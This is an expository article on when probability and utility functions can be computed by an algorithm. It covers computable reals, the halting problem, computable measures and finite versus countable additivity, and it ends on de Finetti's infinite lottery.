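# Computable probability and utility functions

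## Codes, algorithms and real numbers

Decision theory describes an agent with two functions. A probability function assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, which measures how likely the agent thinks the event is. A utility function assigns each outcome a real number, which measures how good the outcome is for the agent. Textbooks usually assume that every event has a probability and every gamble has a value, regardless of where the numbers come from. The study of computable probability and utility functions starts with the question of when an algorithm could supply those numbers. It draws on decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies which operations on real numbers and other infinite objects a machine can carry out.

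The philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild (2025) defines these functions informally in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. A probability function is computable if some algorithm takes a coded description of an event and returns a code for the event's probability. A utility function is computable if some algorithm takes the code of a gamble or event and returns a code for its utility. The algorithm may use any amount of memory and time, as long as it produces each requested approximation after finitely many steps. A proof that no such algorithm exists therefore rules out slow methods as well as fast ones.

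Most of the difficulty hides in the word "code".

### The finite case

Suppose a traveller must choose between two trains. There are three *outcomes*, or complete ways the journey can turn out: she arrives on time, she arrives late, or she does not arrive that day. An *event* is a set of outcomes, so "she arrives" is the set containing the first two. Three outcomes yield 2³ = 8 events, including the empty set and the set of all three. In probability theory, the events must form an *algebra*, which means that the complement of any event and the union of any two events are also events. A *σ-algebra* is an algebra that also contains the union of every infinite sequence of its events, which is an extra requirement only when there are infinitely many events.

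A *gamble* is a probability distribution over outcomes. Say the express gives the traveller probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three outcomes, and the slow train gives her 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Her utilities are 10, 6 and 0. The *expected utility* of a gamble P is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(P) = P(x₁)u(x₁) + P(x₂)u(x₂) + … + P(xₖ)u(xₖ)

The expected utility of the express is 8 + 0.6 + 0 = 8.6, and that of the slow train is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8. Standard decision theory holds that a rational agent prefers the gamble with the greater expected utility, so she should take the express.

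A short program can do all of this from a table of nine numbers. If some entries are irrational (a utility of √2, say), the program uses nearby fractions. To find the probability of an event to within 2⁻ⁿ, it takes each of the three probabilities to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, so the total error is at most three quarters of 2⁻ⁿ. Products need slightly more care, because an error in a probability is multiplied by the corresponding utility, but a finite list of utilities has a largest member, and the program can allow for it. Hence a probability function on a finite set of outcomes is computable exactly when the probability of each event is a computable real number, as *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) states.

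"Computable" here means that an algorithm exists, even if nobody knows which one. Suppose an agent's probability for some event is 1 if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and 0 if not. Mathematicians do not know which case holds, but the probability is still computable, because one trivial program prints 0, another prints 1, and one of the two is correct.

A finite table can't list infinitely many outcomes. The algorithm then has to work from a finite set of instructions, so it becomes important to define "algorithm" exactly.

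### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard definition comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing 1936), which models a person calculating on squared paper. Turing's machine has finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol from a finite stock. At every step it scans one square. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing argued for allowing only finitely many symbols and states because, in an infinite stock, some would differ arbitrarily little. He also sketched a proof that his definition agrees with the one Alonzo Church had just published in quite different terms.

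Turing also showed how to encode a machine's entire table as a single whole number. Every program therefore has a finite code, which another program can take as input. His universal machine takes the description of any machine and reproduces that machine's output.

Once programs can operate on programs, some questions about them have no algorithmic answer. The best known is the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof in a few lines. Suppose a procedure H always solves the problem correctly. Then we can build a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to determine whether p halts on its own code. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops at once. When q runs on its own code, it halts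 if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

Authors commonly credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the problem nor this proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no machine can determine whether another will print digits forever. In 1952 Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument about halting, and in 1958 Martin Davis named the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that no machine can decide whether another ever prints a given symbol, and this problem is easily shown to be equivalent to the halting problem.

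No algorithm can decide whether any given program halts, but an algorithm can list all the programs that do. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, adding each program to the list when it halts. Every halting program eventually appears. A set is *computably enumerable*, or c.e., if an algorithm can list its members. The list can confirm that a program halts but not that it runs forever, because a program that hasn't appeared after a million rounds may still halt in the next. No algorithm can list the programs that never halt. If one could, running both listings side by side until a given program appeared in one of them would solve the halting problem.

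### Real numbers

Finite strings are enough to code whole numbers and fractions. Lopez-Wild codes a fraction by three natural numbers, with (i, j, k) standing for (i − j)/(k + 1). Both (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 3) stand for one half, but this duplication is harmless because every fraction only needs to have at least one code. Probabilities and utilities, however, are real numbers, and there are more real numbers than finite strings, so some real numbers can only have infinite codes.

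Take π. No finite decimal equals it, yet π ought to count as computable, since known algorithms produce as many of its digits as anyone wants. An algorithm that has printed 3.1415 has already confined π to the interval between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and each further digit narrows the interval tenfold. The general definition keeps this feature and drops the decimals. A real number r is *computable* if a single algorithm, given any natural number n, returns a fraction qₙ with

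|r − qₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

The guaranteed error bound is essential. If a sequence of fractions converges to r at an unknown speed, a user can't conclude anything definite about r from any finite number of its terms.

Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace the idea of a computable real number to Émile Borel, who around 1912 called a number computable if, for any n, one can obtain a fraction that differs from it by at most 1/n. Borel had no formal notion of an algorithm, but he required that each operation finish and said he was deliberately ignoring how long it takes in practice.

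Every fraction is computable, and so are √2, e and π, but most real numbers are not. Each computable real has at least one program that approximates it. Programs are finite strings, so we can list them all in a single sequence, and Georg Cantor proved that no sequence contains all the real numbers. So only countably many reals are computable, and the remaining reals are uncountable.

In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a specific non-computable number, which the counting argument does not do. Avigad and Brattka restate his construction in modern terms. Programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and K is the set of numbers whose programs halt when run on their own code. An algorithm can list K without repetition. A running total starts at 0 and grows by 2⁻ᵏ whenever a number k appears in the list. The totals are increasing fractions that never exceed 1, so they converge to some number s. If s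 were computable, an algorithm could decide whether any given k belongs to K. It would approximate s closely enough to find a stage at which the total is less than 2⁻ᵏ below s, then check whether k had appeared. If k had not appeared by then, it never would, because adding 2⁻ᵏ would push the total above s. Since no algorithm decides membership in K, s is not computable.

Numbers like s are *lower semicomputable*. An algorithm can approximate them from below, but its output never shows how far the approximation is from the true value. If a second algorithm approximates the same number from above, the number is computable, because both can be run until their approximations differ by less than 2⁻ⁿ. Since s lies between 0 and 1, it could be an agent's probability that a coin lands heads. The agent's probability function would then not be computable, even though it covers only two outcomes.

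Computable numbers are defined by approximating fractions rather than digits because no algorithm can add two real numbers digit by digit. Hamkins and Nenu show this with an example. Suppose one program prints 0.222… and another prints 0.777…, and we try to print the digits of the sum. As long as the pattern continues, the answer could be 0.999… or 1.000…, and a single larger or smaller digit much later would settle which. The algorithm may therefore have to wait forever before printing even the first digit. Fractions with bounded errors are easy to add, since the sum of the (n+1)th approximations has an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Turing first used digits in his definition but, as Avigad and Brattka explain, he noticed the defect and published a correction in 1937. Both definitions pick out exactly the same computable numbers. They differ only when those numbers become inputs to further computations,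 and a theory of probability and utility consists largely of such computations.

### Computing with infinite codes

Turing's 1936 machines start with a blank tape or a finite description and print forever, so they have infinite output but no infinite input. Turing wrote that one cannot define computable functions of a real variable in general, "since there is no general method of describing a real number", and he confined himself to functions of computable numbers. The later theory, whose standard form is due to Klaus Weihrauch, removes this limit with the *type-two machine*. It has one or more infinite, read-only input tapes, work tapes for intermediate calculations, and an output tape on which it writes from left to right. A function from real numbers to real numbers is computable if such a machine turns every code of x (a sequence of fractions with the error bounds above) into a code of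 f(x).

The machine may never erase anything on the output tape. Lopez-Wild explains that if the machine could change what it had written, no finite stretch of output would carry reliable information, and at any finite time the machine has written only a finite stretch. Turing's machines already followed this rule, since they could erase only their rough notes.

This rule implies that every computable function on the real numbers is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the input produce changes in the output as small as one likes. This is because the machine produces each piece of output after finitely many steps, and in that time it can read only a finite part of the input.

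To prove this, suppose a machine computes f and is given a code q₀, q₁, q₂, … of x in which each qᵢ lies within 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ of x, twice as close as the definition requires. The machine writes a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x) after reading no further than some entry qₘ. Now let y be any number within 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ of x. Every entry qᵢ up to qₘ lies within 2⁻ⁱ of y, so some code of y begins with these entries. Given that code, the machine follows the same steps and writes the same fraction, which must therefore also lie within 2⁻ⁿ of f(y). So f(x) and f(y) differ by at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. According to Avigad and Brattka, Borel had already remarked that a function cannot be computable unless it is continuous at every computable value of the variable.

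Let h(x) be 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. A person who minds being in debt, but does not care how much she owes or owns, has roughly this utility for her bank balance. No program can compute h, because of the jump at 0. Suppose the machine reads the code 0, 0, 0, … for the number 0. Since h(0) = 1, it must at some point write a fraction of at least 3/4. Suppose it has by then read the entries up to number m. The number −2⁻ᵐ also has a code that begins with those same zeros, so on that code the machine again writes a fraction of at least 3/4, even though h(−2⁻ᵐ) = 0. Every program has this problem, because the entries that distinguish the two numbers come after the ones the machine has read.

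Extra computing power does not help either. An *oracle* is an imagined outside source of answers to questions that no algorithm can settle, such as the halting problem. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* notes that a type-two machine with an oracle still cannot compute a discontinuous real function, because it too reads its input a finite piece at a time. Conversely, every continuous function is computable with a suitable oracle, as *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) states in its summary of the theory. Continuity is thus necessary for computability but not sufficient. For example, the constant function whose value is Specker's number s is continuous, but no ordinary machine can compute it.

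### Comparing two real numbers

An agent who compares two probabilities, or the values of two gambles, has to determine which of two real numbers is greater. Suppose a and b are computable, with approximations aₙ and bₙ that are each correct to within 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm can test whether a < b by computing the pairs (aₙ, bₙ) in order and stopping as soon as bₙ − aₙ exceeds 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. The difference is then too large to be due to the errors, so a must be less than b. If a is less than b, the test always stops, at the latest when 2⁻ⁿ is less than (b − a)/4. Running the tests for a < b and b < a in parallel therefore finds the greater number whenever a and b are unequal.

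If the numbers are equal, the test runs for ever. No algorithm can confirm equality in general. For any program p, let a(p) be 2⁻ᵗ if p halts after exactly t steps, and 0 if p never halts. This number is computable, because we can find it to within 2⁻ⁿ by running p for n steps. If p has halted by then, we know the exact value, and if it has not, 0 is close enough. But a(p) equals 0 exactly when p never halts. An algorithm that confirmed every true equation between computable reals could therefore be used to list all the programs that never halt, which no algorithm can do.

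One can sometimes prove that two given gambles have the same expected utility, but no single procedure can decide this for every pair. H. Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that equality of computable real numbers is undecidable. Avigad and Brattka interpret Borel as having recognized this four decades earlier, when he wrote that enough precision will reveal any difference between two computable numbers, but that in general one does not know in advance whether they differ.

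*A topological view on algebraic computation models* describes a way to express this one-sidedness in computable analysis. "Not confirmed" has the single code 0000…, and every sequence containing a 1 is a code for "confirmed". A machine that tests whether a < b prints zeros while it works and a 1 if it succeeds. No machine can swap the two answers, because it would have to print a 1 when given only zeros, and it would do so after reading finitely many of them, when a 1 might still follow.

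### Which codes are acceptable

A machine works on codes, so changing the code can change which functions are computable. Suppose every code of a real number began with an extra symbol, "+" for zero and positive numbers and "−" for negative ones. The step function h would then be trivial to compute, because the machine would only have to read the first symbol. But addition would no longer be computable. To write the first symbol of a sum such as 1 + (−1), a machine would have to determine whether the total is negative, and it cannot do that from any finite part of the fractions.

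A code can also contain too little information. If a code of x were just an increasing sequence of fractions with limit x, no machine could compute even the function that takes x to −x, because lower bounds on x provide no lower bounds on −x.

An *admissible* code avoids both faults. *Representation Theory of Compact Metric Spaces and Computational Complexity of Continuous Data* (2018) takes the definition from Weihrauch. First, the map from codes to objects must be continuous, so that a long enough initial part of the code determines the object as closely as one likes. Increasing sequences fail this condition, because finitely many lower bounds on x don't limit how large x can be. Second, every other code that meets the first condition must translate continuously into this one. The code with the extra sign and ordinary digits both fail the second condition, because error-bounded fractions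 do not translate continuously into either. Error-bounded fractions meet both conditions. For admissible codes, a function is continuous exactly when some continuous operation on codes carries it out, which justifies the step from "machines read finitely much" to "computable functions are continuous".

Lopez-Wild uses a somewhat stricter version, in which the translations must be computable, not just continuous. If a machine can translate two codes into each other, they make the same functions computable, so it doesn't matter which one is used. He compares codes with a standard one that lists the basic neighbourhoods containing the object. For a real number, these are the intervals with rational endpoints that contain it. A code of π, for example, lists (3, 4), (3.1, 3.2) and every other such interval around π, in any order. This kind of code doesn't rely on arithmetic, and it works for any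 space that has countably many basic neighbourhoods, provided that for any two points some neighbourhood contains one and not the other. The coded objects can therefore be events or gambles as well as numbers.

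## Computable probability on infinite outcome spaces

Suppose someone tosses a coin forever. An outcome is then an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and an event is a set of such sequences. Cantor's argument that the real numbers can't be listed also applies to these sequences. Each sequence forms an event by itself, so there are uncountably many events but only countably many finite codes. The same problem arises for any infinite σ-algebra, because it has at least as many events as there are real numbers. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu count this against decision theories that require an infinite σ-algebra.

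The standard solution is to choose a countable set of *simple events* that have finite codes and compute their probabilities, which determine the probabilities of all other events.

### Infinite sequences of coin tosses

For coin tosses, the simple events are those that depend on finitely many tosses. Write [σ] for the set of all infinite sequences that begin with the finite string σ, so that [HTH] is the event that the first three tosses land heads, tails, heads. Such a set is a *cylinder*. The whole space has probability 1, and the probability of each string must divide between its two continuations:

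P([σ]) = P([σH]) + P([σT])

By Carathéodory's extension theorem, numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy these conditions extend uniquely to a countably additive probability, called a *measure*, on the *Borel* events, which form the smallest σ-algebra containing every cylinder. (A finitely additive extension need not be unique.) Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, therefore identifies a measure with its values on the cylinders and calls it computable if P([σ]) is a computable real number *uniformly* in σ.

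"Uniformly" means that a single program takes any string σ and number n and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P([σ]). Requiring only that each string have its own program would be a weaker condition. For example, let K again be the set of numbers whose programs halt when run on their own code, and suppose that the tosses are independent and that toss k lands heads with probability 1/4 if k is in K and 1/2 if it is not. The probability of any string is a product of finitely many fractions, so some program prints it. But no single program can compute the probability of every string. If one could, we could add up the probabilities of all strings of length k that end in heads, find the probability of heads on toss k to within 1/16, and so decide whether k is in K.

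The measure for a fair coin is computable, since it gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. A coin that lands heads with probability p gives a string with h heads and t tails the probability pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ, which is computable whenever p is. If p is Specker's number s, the measure is not computable, since P([H]) = s.

An agent who doesn't know the coin's bias can still have a computable measure. In a case adapted from Zaffora Blando, she gives probability 1/4 to the coin being fair and 3/4 to its landing heads a third of the time. Her probability for heads on the first toss is 3/8, and her probability for two heads is 1/4 · 1/4 + 3/4 · 1/9 = 7/48. This is slightly more than (3/8)² = 9/64, because a head on the first toss is some evidence that the coin is fair.

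### Computable Polish spaces

Sums of money and arrival times are real numbers, not sequences of tosses. Lopez-Wild points out that economists regularly define utilities on intervals of the real line and use gambles with normal distributions, which a theory restricted to finitely many possible prizes would exclude. The usual setting for the general theory is a *computable Polish space*. This is a set of points with a distance d between any two of them, together with a list of simple points s₀, s₁, s₂, … that satisfies three conditions:

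- The space is complete, which means that whenever the terms of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence has a limit in the space.
- The simple points are dense, so every point has simple points as close to it as one likes.
- The distances d(sᵢ, sⱼ) are computable real numbers, uniformly in i and j.

The real line is such a space, with the rational numbers as its simple points. The space of coin-toss sequences is another. The distance between two sequences is 2⁻ⁿ if they first differ at place n, and the simple points are the sequences that are all tails from some place on. A point is computable if an algorithm, given n, finds a simple point within 2⁻ⁿ of it. On the real line, this is the definition of a computable real number. The *ball* B(s, r) is the set of points whose distance from s is less than r. Balls with simple centres and rational radii have finite codes. They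 are the open intervals with rational endpoints on the real line, and the cylinders on the space of coin-toss sequences.

On the real line, it is too strict to require that a computable measure give every such ball a computable probability, uniformly. List all programs as p₁, p₂, p₃, … and let xₖ be k + a(pₖ), where a(p) is again the computable number that equals 2⁻ᵗ if p halts after exactly t steps and 0 if it never halts. Suppose a gamble pays xₖ dollars with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A machine can simulate it by tossing a fair coin to choose k and then approximating xₖ. But the interval from k to k + 1, without its endpoints, has probability 2⁻ᵏ if pₖ halts and 0 if it doesn't, so an algorithm for the probabilities of intervals would solve the halting problem. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) notes that the probability of a ball under a computable measure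 is lower semicomputable but not always computable.

Hoyrup and Rojas (2007), in *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Löf randomness over metric spaces*, avoid the difficulty by treating each measure as a point in a space of measures. The simple points of this space are the measures that divide all the probability among finitely many simple outcomes in rational shares, such as "5 dollars with probability 1/3, otherwise nothing". A finite list of outcomes and shares is a code for such a measure. The distance between two measures P and Q is the *Prokhorov metric*,

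ρ(P, Q) = inf{ε > 0 : P(A) ≤ Q(Aᵋ) + ε for every Borel set A},

where Aᵋ is the set of points at a distance less than ε from A, and "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound. In words, P and Q are close if no event is much more probable under P than a slightly enlarged version of it is under Q. (The condition looks one-sided, but it gives the same distance when P and Q change places.)

Two measures can therefore be close because their probabilities differ slightly or because their prizes do. If one gamble pays a dollar with probability 0.5 and another pays it with probability 0.6, their distance is 0.1. If one gamble certainly pays nothing and another certainly pays a cent, their distance is 0.01. A stricter metric, the total variation distance, takes the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It puts the second pair at the maximum distance of 1,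 because the event "the prize is exactly zero" has probability 1 under one gamble and 0 under the other. It would be useless here, because no simple measure comes near the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1: some finite set of points has probability 1 under the simple measure and 0 under the uniform one. In the Prokhorov metric, we can approximate the uniform distribution by dividing the interval into 2ⁿ⁻¹ equal parts and putting an equal share of probability at the midpoint of each. No probability has to move further than 2⁻ⁿ, so the distance is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

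Hoyrup and Rojas prove that the measures on a computable Polish space, with this metric and these simple points, form a computable Polish space. The main step is showing that an algorithm can compute the distance between two simple measures. The formula ranges over all Borel sets, but P divides its probability among finitely many points, so the algorithm only has to check the finitely many sets A of those points. A measure is *computable* if it is a computable point of the new space, which means that an algorithm, given n, returns a simple measure within 2⁻ⁿ of it. A gamble can therefore be encoded in the same way as a real number and given to a machine as input.

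### Equivalent definitions and familiar distributions

Several other definitions are equivalent. One uses *c.e. open* events, which are unions of balls that an algorithm can list. Hoyrup and Rojas show that a measure P is computable if and only if P(U) is lower semicomputable, uniformly for all c.e. open events U. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) uses this criterion as its definition, and *On computability and disintegration* (2015) also gives it.

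Lower bounds are enough because the total probability is always 1. On the space of coin tosses, the complement of a cylinder is a finite union of other cylinders, so a lower bound on the complement's probability gives an upper bound on the cylinder's. The general definition therefore agrees with Zaffora Blando's for coin tosses.

It also suffices to approximate the probabilities of finite unions of balls from below. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* states this criterion for single balls. That works on the real line, where any finite union of open intervals is a finite union of disjoint intervals, whose lower bounds add up. On other spaces, balls can overlap in more complicated ways, and then lower bounds for two balls give no better bound for their union than the larger of the two. Hoyrup and Rojas's proof therefore uses finite unions.

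*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) describes the computable distributions as those that a Turing machine with access to random bits can sample to arbitrary accuracy. The gamble with prizes xₖ has such a distribution, even though nobody can compute the probabilities of all its intervals.

Most textbook distributions are computable. According to *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012), a measure is computable if it has a computable density function, so a normal distribution is computable whenever its mean and standard deviation are. However, the same paper notes that unless the complexity classes P and #P are equal, some measures can't be computed efficiently even though their densities can. Efficient here means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the precision requested.

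The parameters must be computable. Huttegger and colleagues describe a uniform distribution that is not computable because the endpoints of its interval are not computable. A simpler version of their example uses Specker's number s. Under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to s, the probability of an outcome between 0 and a fraction q smaller than s is q/s. Since s can be approximated only from below, q/s can be approximated only from above, but a computable measure must be approximable from below.

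### Which events have computable probabilities

Given a computable measure, an algorithm can compute the probability of any simple event about coin tosses by adding up the probabilities of cylinders. Hoyrup and Rojas conclude that an algorithm can compute probabilities from the measure's code only for events in "a very small part of the Borel sigma-field".

C.e. open events are those that finite observation can confirm. An event is c.e. open exactly when some machine that reads the code of the outcome halts if the event has occurred and runs forever if it has not. "A head eventually comes up" is an example. An algorithm can list the cylinders of such an event, remove any overlaps and add up the probabilities, but in general this only approximates the event's probability from below, and so gives only upper bounds on the probability of its complement.

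If both an event and its complement are c.e. open, the two sets of bounds together determine the event's probability. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, calls these events *almost-computable*. When the listing of the event has accumulated probability a and the listing of its complement has accumulated b, the event's probability lies between a and 1 − b. The gap between these bounds shrinks to zero because the two totals approach numbers that add up to 1.

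Which events the definition adds to the simple ones depends on the space. If the outcomes are whole numbers, and the simple events are the finite sets and their complements, then an event is almost-computable exactly when an algorithm can decide which numbers belong to it. The set of even numbers is therefore almost-computable but not simple. On the space of coin tosses, every almost-computable event is simple. The cylinders listed for such an event and its complement cover the space, and finitely many of them are enough. If no finite number covered the space, then no finite number would cover [H], or no finite number would cover [T]. We could pick a string that no finite number cover, extend it by one toss in the same way, and continue forever. One of the listed cylinders must contain the resulting infinite sequence. That cylinder alone covers one of the strings we picked, which is a contradiction.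 So finitely many listed cylinders cover the space, and the event is the union of those from its own list.

Probabilists usually ignore sets of probability zero, and doing so here makes the idea much more useful. Suppose U and V are c.e. open events, with U inside A and V inside its complement, and P(U) + P(V) = 1. An algorithm can then compute P(A) from the same two bounds, even if some outcomes are in neither U nor V. Hoyrup and Rojas call A *almost decidable* if, in addition, every ball contains points of U or V.

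They also prove that every computable measure has plenty of almost decidable balls. Spheres of different radii around the same centre don't overlap, so at most k of them can have a probability of 1/k or more. So only countably many radii give a sphere with positive probability, and an algorithm can find radii that avoid them all. In the gamble with prizes xₖ, the interval from k to k + 1 caused trouble because its lower endpoint might have positive probability. If we raise that endpoint to k + 1/3, the interval contains xₖ only if pₖ halts after one step, which is easy to check.

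These well-behaved balls make it possible to translate any computable measure into one on coin tosses, so examples about coin tosses are more general than they look. To translate an outcome, we list the balls and record 1 for each ball the outcome lies inside and 0 for each ball it lies outside. Hoyrup and Rojas show that the resulting sequence has a computable distribution, and that an algorithm can recover the outcome from it except in cases of total probability zero. For the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, we can use ordinary binary digits, which correspond to tosses of a fair coin. Some numbers have two binary expansions, which makes binary digits a poor code for arithmetic, but those numbers have total probability zero.

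### Two events about a fair coin

Let A be the event that the first head comes at an even toss. It is the union of [TH], [TTTH], [TTTTTH] and so on, so its probability is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

The first k terms fall short of the sum by exactly 4⁻ᵏ/3, so an algorithm can stop once this error is small enough. It could also use the complement, which consists of [H], [TTH], [TTTTH] and so on, together with the sequence in which every toss lands tails. The all-tails sequence prevents A from being almost-computable in Lopez-Wild's sense. After any finite run of tails, the first head may still come at an even toss, so no cylinder inside the complement contains this sequence. But the sequence has probability zero, because for every n it belongs to a cylinder of probability 2⁻ⁿ, and A is therefore almost decidable.

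A may not be almost decidable under a different measure. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and 1/2 to its having tails on both sides. The all-tails sequence then has probability 1/2, so A is no longer almost decidable, although its probability, 1/6, is still computable. Almost decidable events always have computable probabilities, but other events can have them too.

The bias of the coin can also be an input. If the coin lands heads with probability p > 0, the probability of A is (1 − p)/(2 − p), which approaches 1/2 as p approaches 0. But when p equals 0, no head ever comes up, and the probability of A is 0. The probability therefore jumps at p = 0, and no machine can compute a function that jumps. For each coin with a computable bias, some algorithm computes the probability of A, but no single algorithm computes it for all such coins from the code of the bias.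 Hoyrup and Rojas prove that a machine can always take codes of a measure and an open event and produce lower bounds that converge to the event's probability.

Now let E be the event that the first head comes at toss n + 1 for some n in K. It is c.e. open, because whenever an algorithm lists a new member n of K, it can also list the cylinder for n tails followed by a head. This cylinder has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ if the coin is fair, and the cylinders don't overlap, so

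P(E) = the sum of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ over all n in K = s/2.

In binary, digit n + 1 of P(E) is 1 if program n halts on its own code and 0 otherwise. Computing P(E) would therefore make it possible to compute s, which is impossible. Yet the measure itself is simple, since it gives each string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ.

An agent has to price a ticket that pays a dollar if E occurs. If the first head comes at toss 8, for example, the ticket pays if program 7 halts on its own code. Before the tosses begin, she can run programs for as long as she likes to raise her lower bound on the ticket's value. She also gets an upper bound by assuming that every program that hasn't halted yet will. But no algorithm can narrow the gap between the bounds to whatever size she requests.

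A theorem of measure theory guarantees that every event has arbitrarily close simple approximations, but not that an algorithm can find them. For any event and any ε > 0, there is a simple event that differs from it only on a set of probability less than ε. Keeping only the members of K up to 100, for example, gives a simple event that differs from E with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰¹. This simple event has a finite code, a list of some of the numbers from 1 to 100. But no algorithm can produce the correct list for every cut-off, because that would decide membership in K.

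Lopez-Wild states that almost-computable events are closed under computable unions. This can hold only for finite unions, because E is a computable union of cylinders and its probability is not computable.

Another obstacle comes from how events are coded, and it affects every measure. For any program p, we can write an algorithm that runs p and, if p halts, lists [H] and [T]. The event it lists is the whole space, with probability 1, if p halts, and the empty set, with probability 0, if it doesn't. An algorithm that computed the probability of every c.e. open event from its code would therefore solve the halting problem. The whole space and the empty set both have computable probabilities, but no algorithm can always tell from the code which of them is listed. The probability of E, by contrast, is uncomputable however we code E.

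Yet an event can be much harder to observe than E and still have a well-known probability. For example, no finite number of tosses can confirm or refute that the proportion of heads tends to 1/2. By the strong law of large numbers, this event has probability 1 if the coin is fair and, as Zaffora Blando notes, probability 0 if it lands heads a third of the time. Listing cylinders would not have given us these values. A computable measure lets us compute the probabilities of enough simple events to determine the rest, and lower bounds for the c.e. open ones. It does not provide an algorithm for the probability of every event that one can describe, so other events each need a separate argument.

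### Using fewer events

If infinite unions cause the trouble, one response is to stop requiring them, as Gaifman and Liu propose for the decision theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences. He thought countable additivity was too sophisticated to demand of every rational agent, but his proof still needed the events to form a σ-algebra, a requirement he admitted might seem "peculiar". Gaifman and Liu prove that a Boolean algebra, closed under complements and finite unions, is enough. Their main condition is that if the agent considers E more probable than F, all the possibilities can be divided into finitely many parts so small that she still considers E more probable than the union of F with any one of them. Exactly one finitely additive probability function then agrees with her judgements.

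The agent gives up exact division of events. With a σ-algebra, Savage could show that every event has a part with exactly a third of its probability, or any other proportion. Gaifman and Liu's version guarantees only parts whose proportions come as close to a third as one likes. For example, every simple event about a fair coin has a probability of the form m/2ⁿ, so none has probability 1/3, but the unions of the first few cylinders in A have probabilities 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, which approach 1/3. Gaifman and Liu argue that approximate division is good enough for assigning utilities to outcomes, at least when each act has only finitely many possible consequences, and that a theory of practical decisions needs nothing more.

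A Boolean algebra can be countable even when it is infinite, so every event in it can have a finite code, and a single algorithm could in principle cover them all. Gaifman and Liu had a different purpose. They give their idealized agent unlimited powers of deduction and computation, and by "more realistic" they mean that she doesn't have to conceive of such extravagant possibilities. A countable algebra also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are computable. A coin that lands heads with probability s has the same simple events as a fair coin, but its probability function on them is not computable. A computable theory has to add two requirements, both of which Lopez-Wild includes in his definitions. One algorithm must find the codes of complements, unions and intersections from the codes of the events involved, and another must compute the probabilities uniformly.

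The algebra of simple events is also rather poor. It does not contain A, or even the event that a head eventually comes up. An agent who wants to bet on such events can add them, provided that they are c.e. open and that she can compute their probabilities. Huttegger and colleagues prove that if she adds a computable sequence of such events to a suitable stock of simple ones, every event in the enlarged algebra still has a computable probability, uniformly. The reason is easiest to see for two events U and V, which satisfy

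P(U ∪ V) = P(U) + P(V) − P(U ∩ V).

Both the union and the intersection are c.e. open, so an algorithm can approximate their probabilities from below. Since P(U) and P(V) are computable, the algorithm can use the formula to turn each lower bound for the intersection into an upper bound for the union. With bounds on both sides, it can compute P(U ∪ V) to any accuracy. The algebra can therefore include A but not E.

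## Must a computable probability be countably additive?

The computable measures of the previous section are countably additive by definition. Savage's theory and Gaifman and Liu's version of it require only finite additivity, so an agent can satisfy their axioms with a merely finitely additive probability function. Lopez-Wild argues that no such function is computable. If he is right, requiring probabilities to be computable settles whether they must be countably additive, which theorists of subjective probability have disputed since the 1930s.

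### De Finetti's lottery

Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted probabilities as degrees of belief, imagined a lottery with one ticket for each positive integer. Exactly one ticket wins, and the agent considers every ticket equally likely to win. Under countable additivity, she cannot assign the tickets any probability, because a positive one would make the infinite sum exceed 1, and 0 would make the sum 0 although some ticket is certain to win. If only finite additivity is required, she can give every ticket probability 0 and the whole lottery probability 1. Every finite set of tickets then has probability 0, and every *cofinite* set, meaning one that contains all but finitely many tickets, has probability 1.

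De Finetti concluded that countable additivity should not be a general rule. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, reconstructs his reasoning. Everyone allows a uniform distribution over finitely many lottery tickets and over an interval of real numbers, so it would be odd to forbid one over a countable infinity of tickets. Countable additivity also forces the agent to put at least 99% of her probability on some finite set of tickets, even if she sees no reason to favour any of them. De Finetti thought that a purely formal axiom should not constrain opinions in this way.

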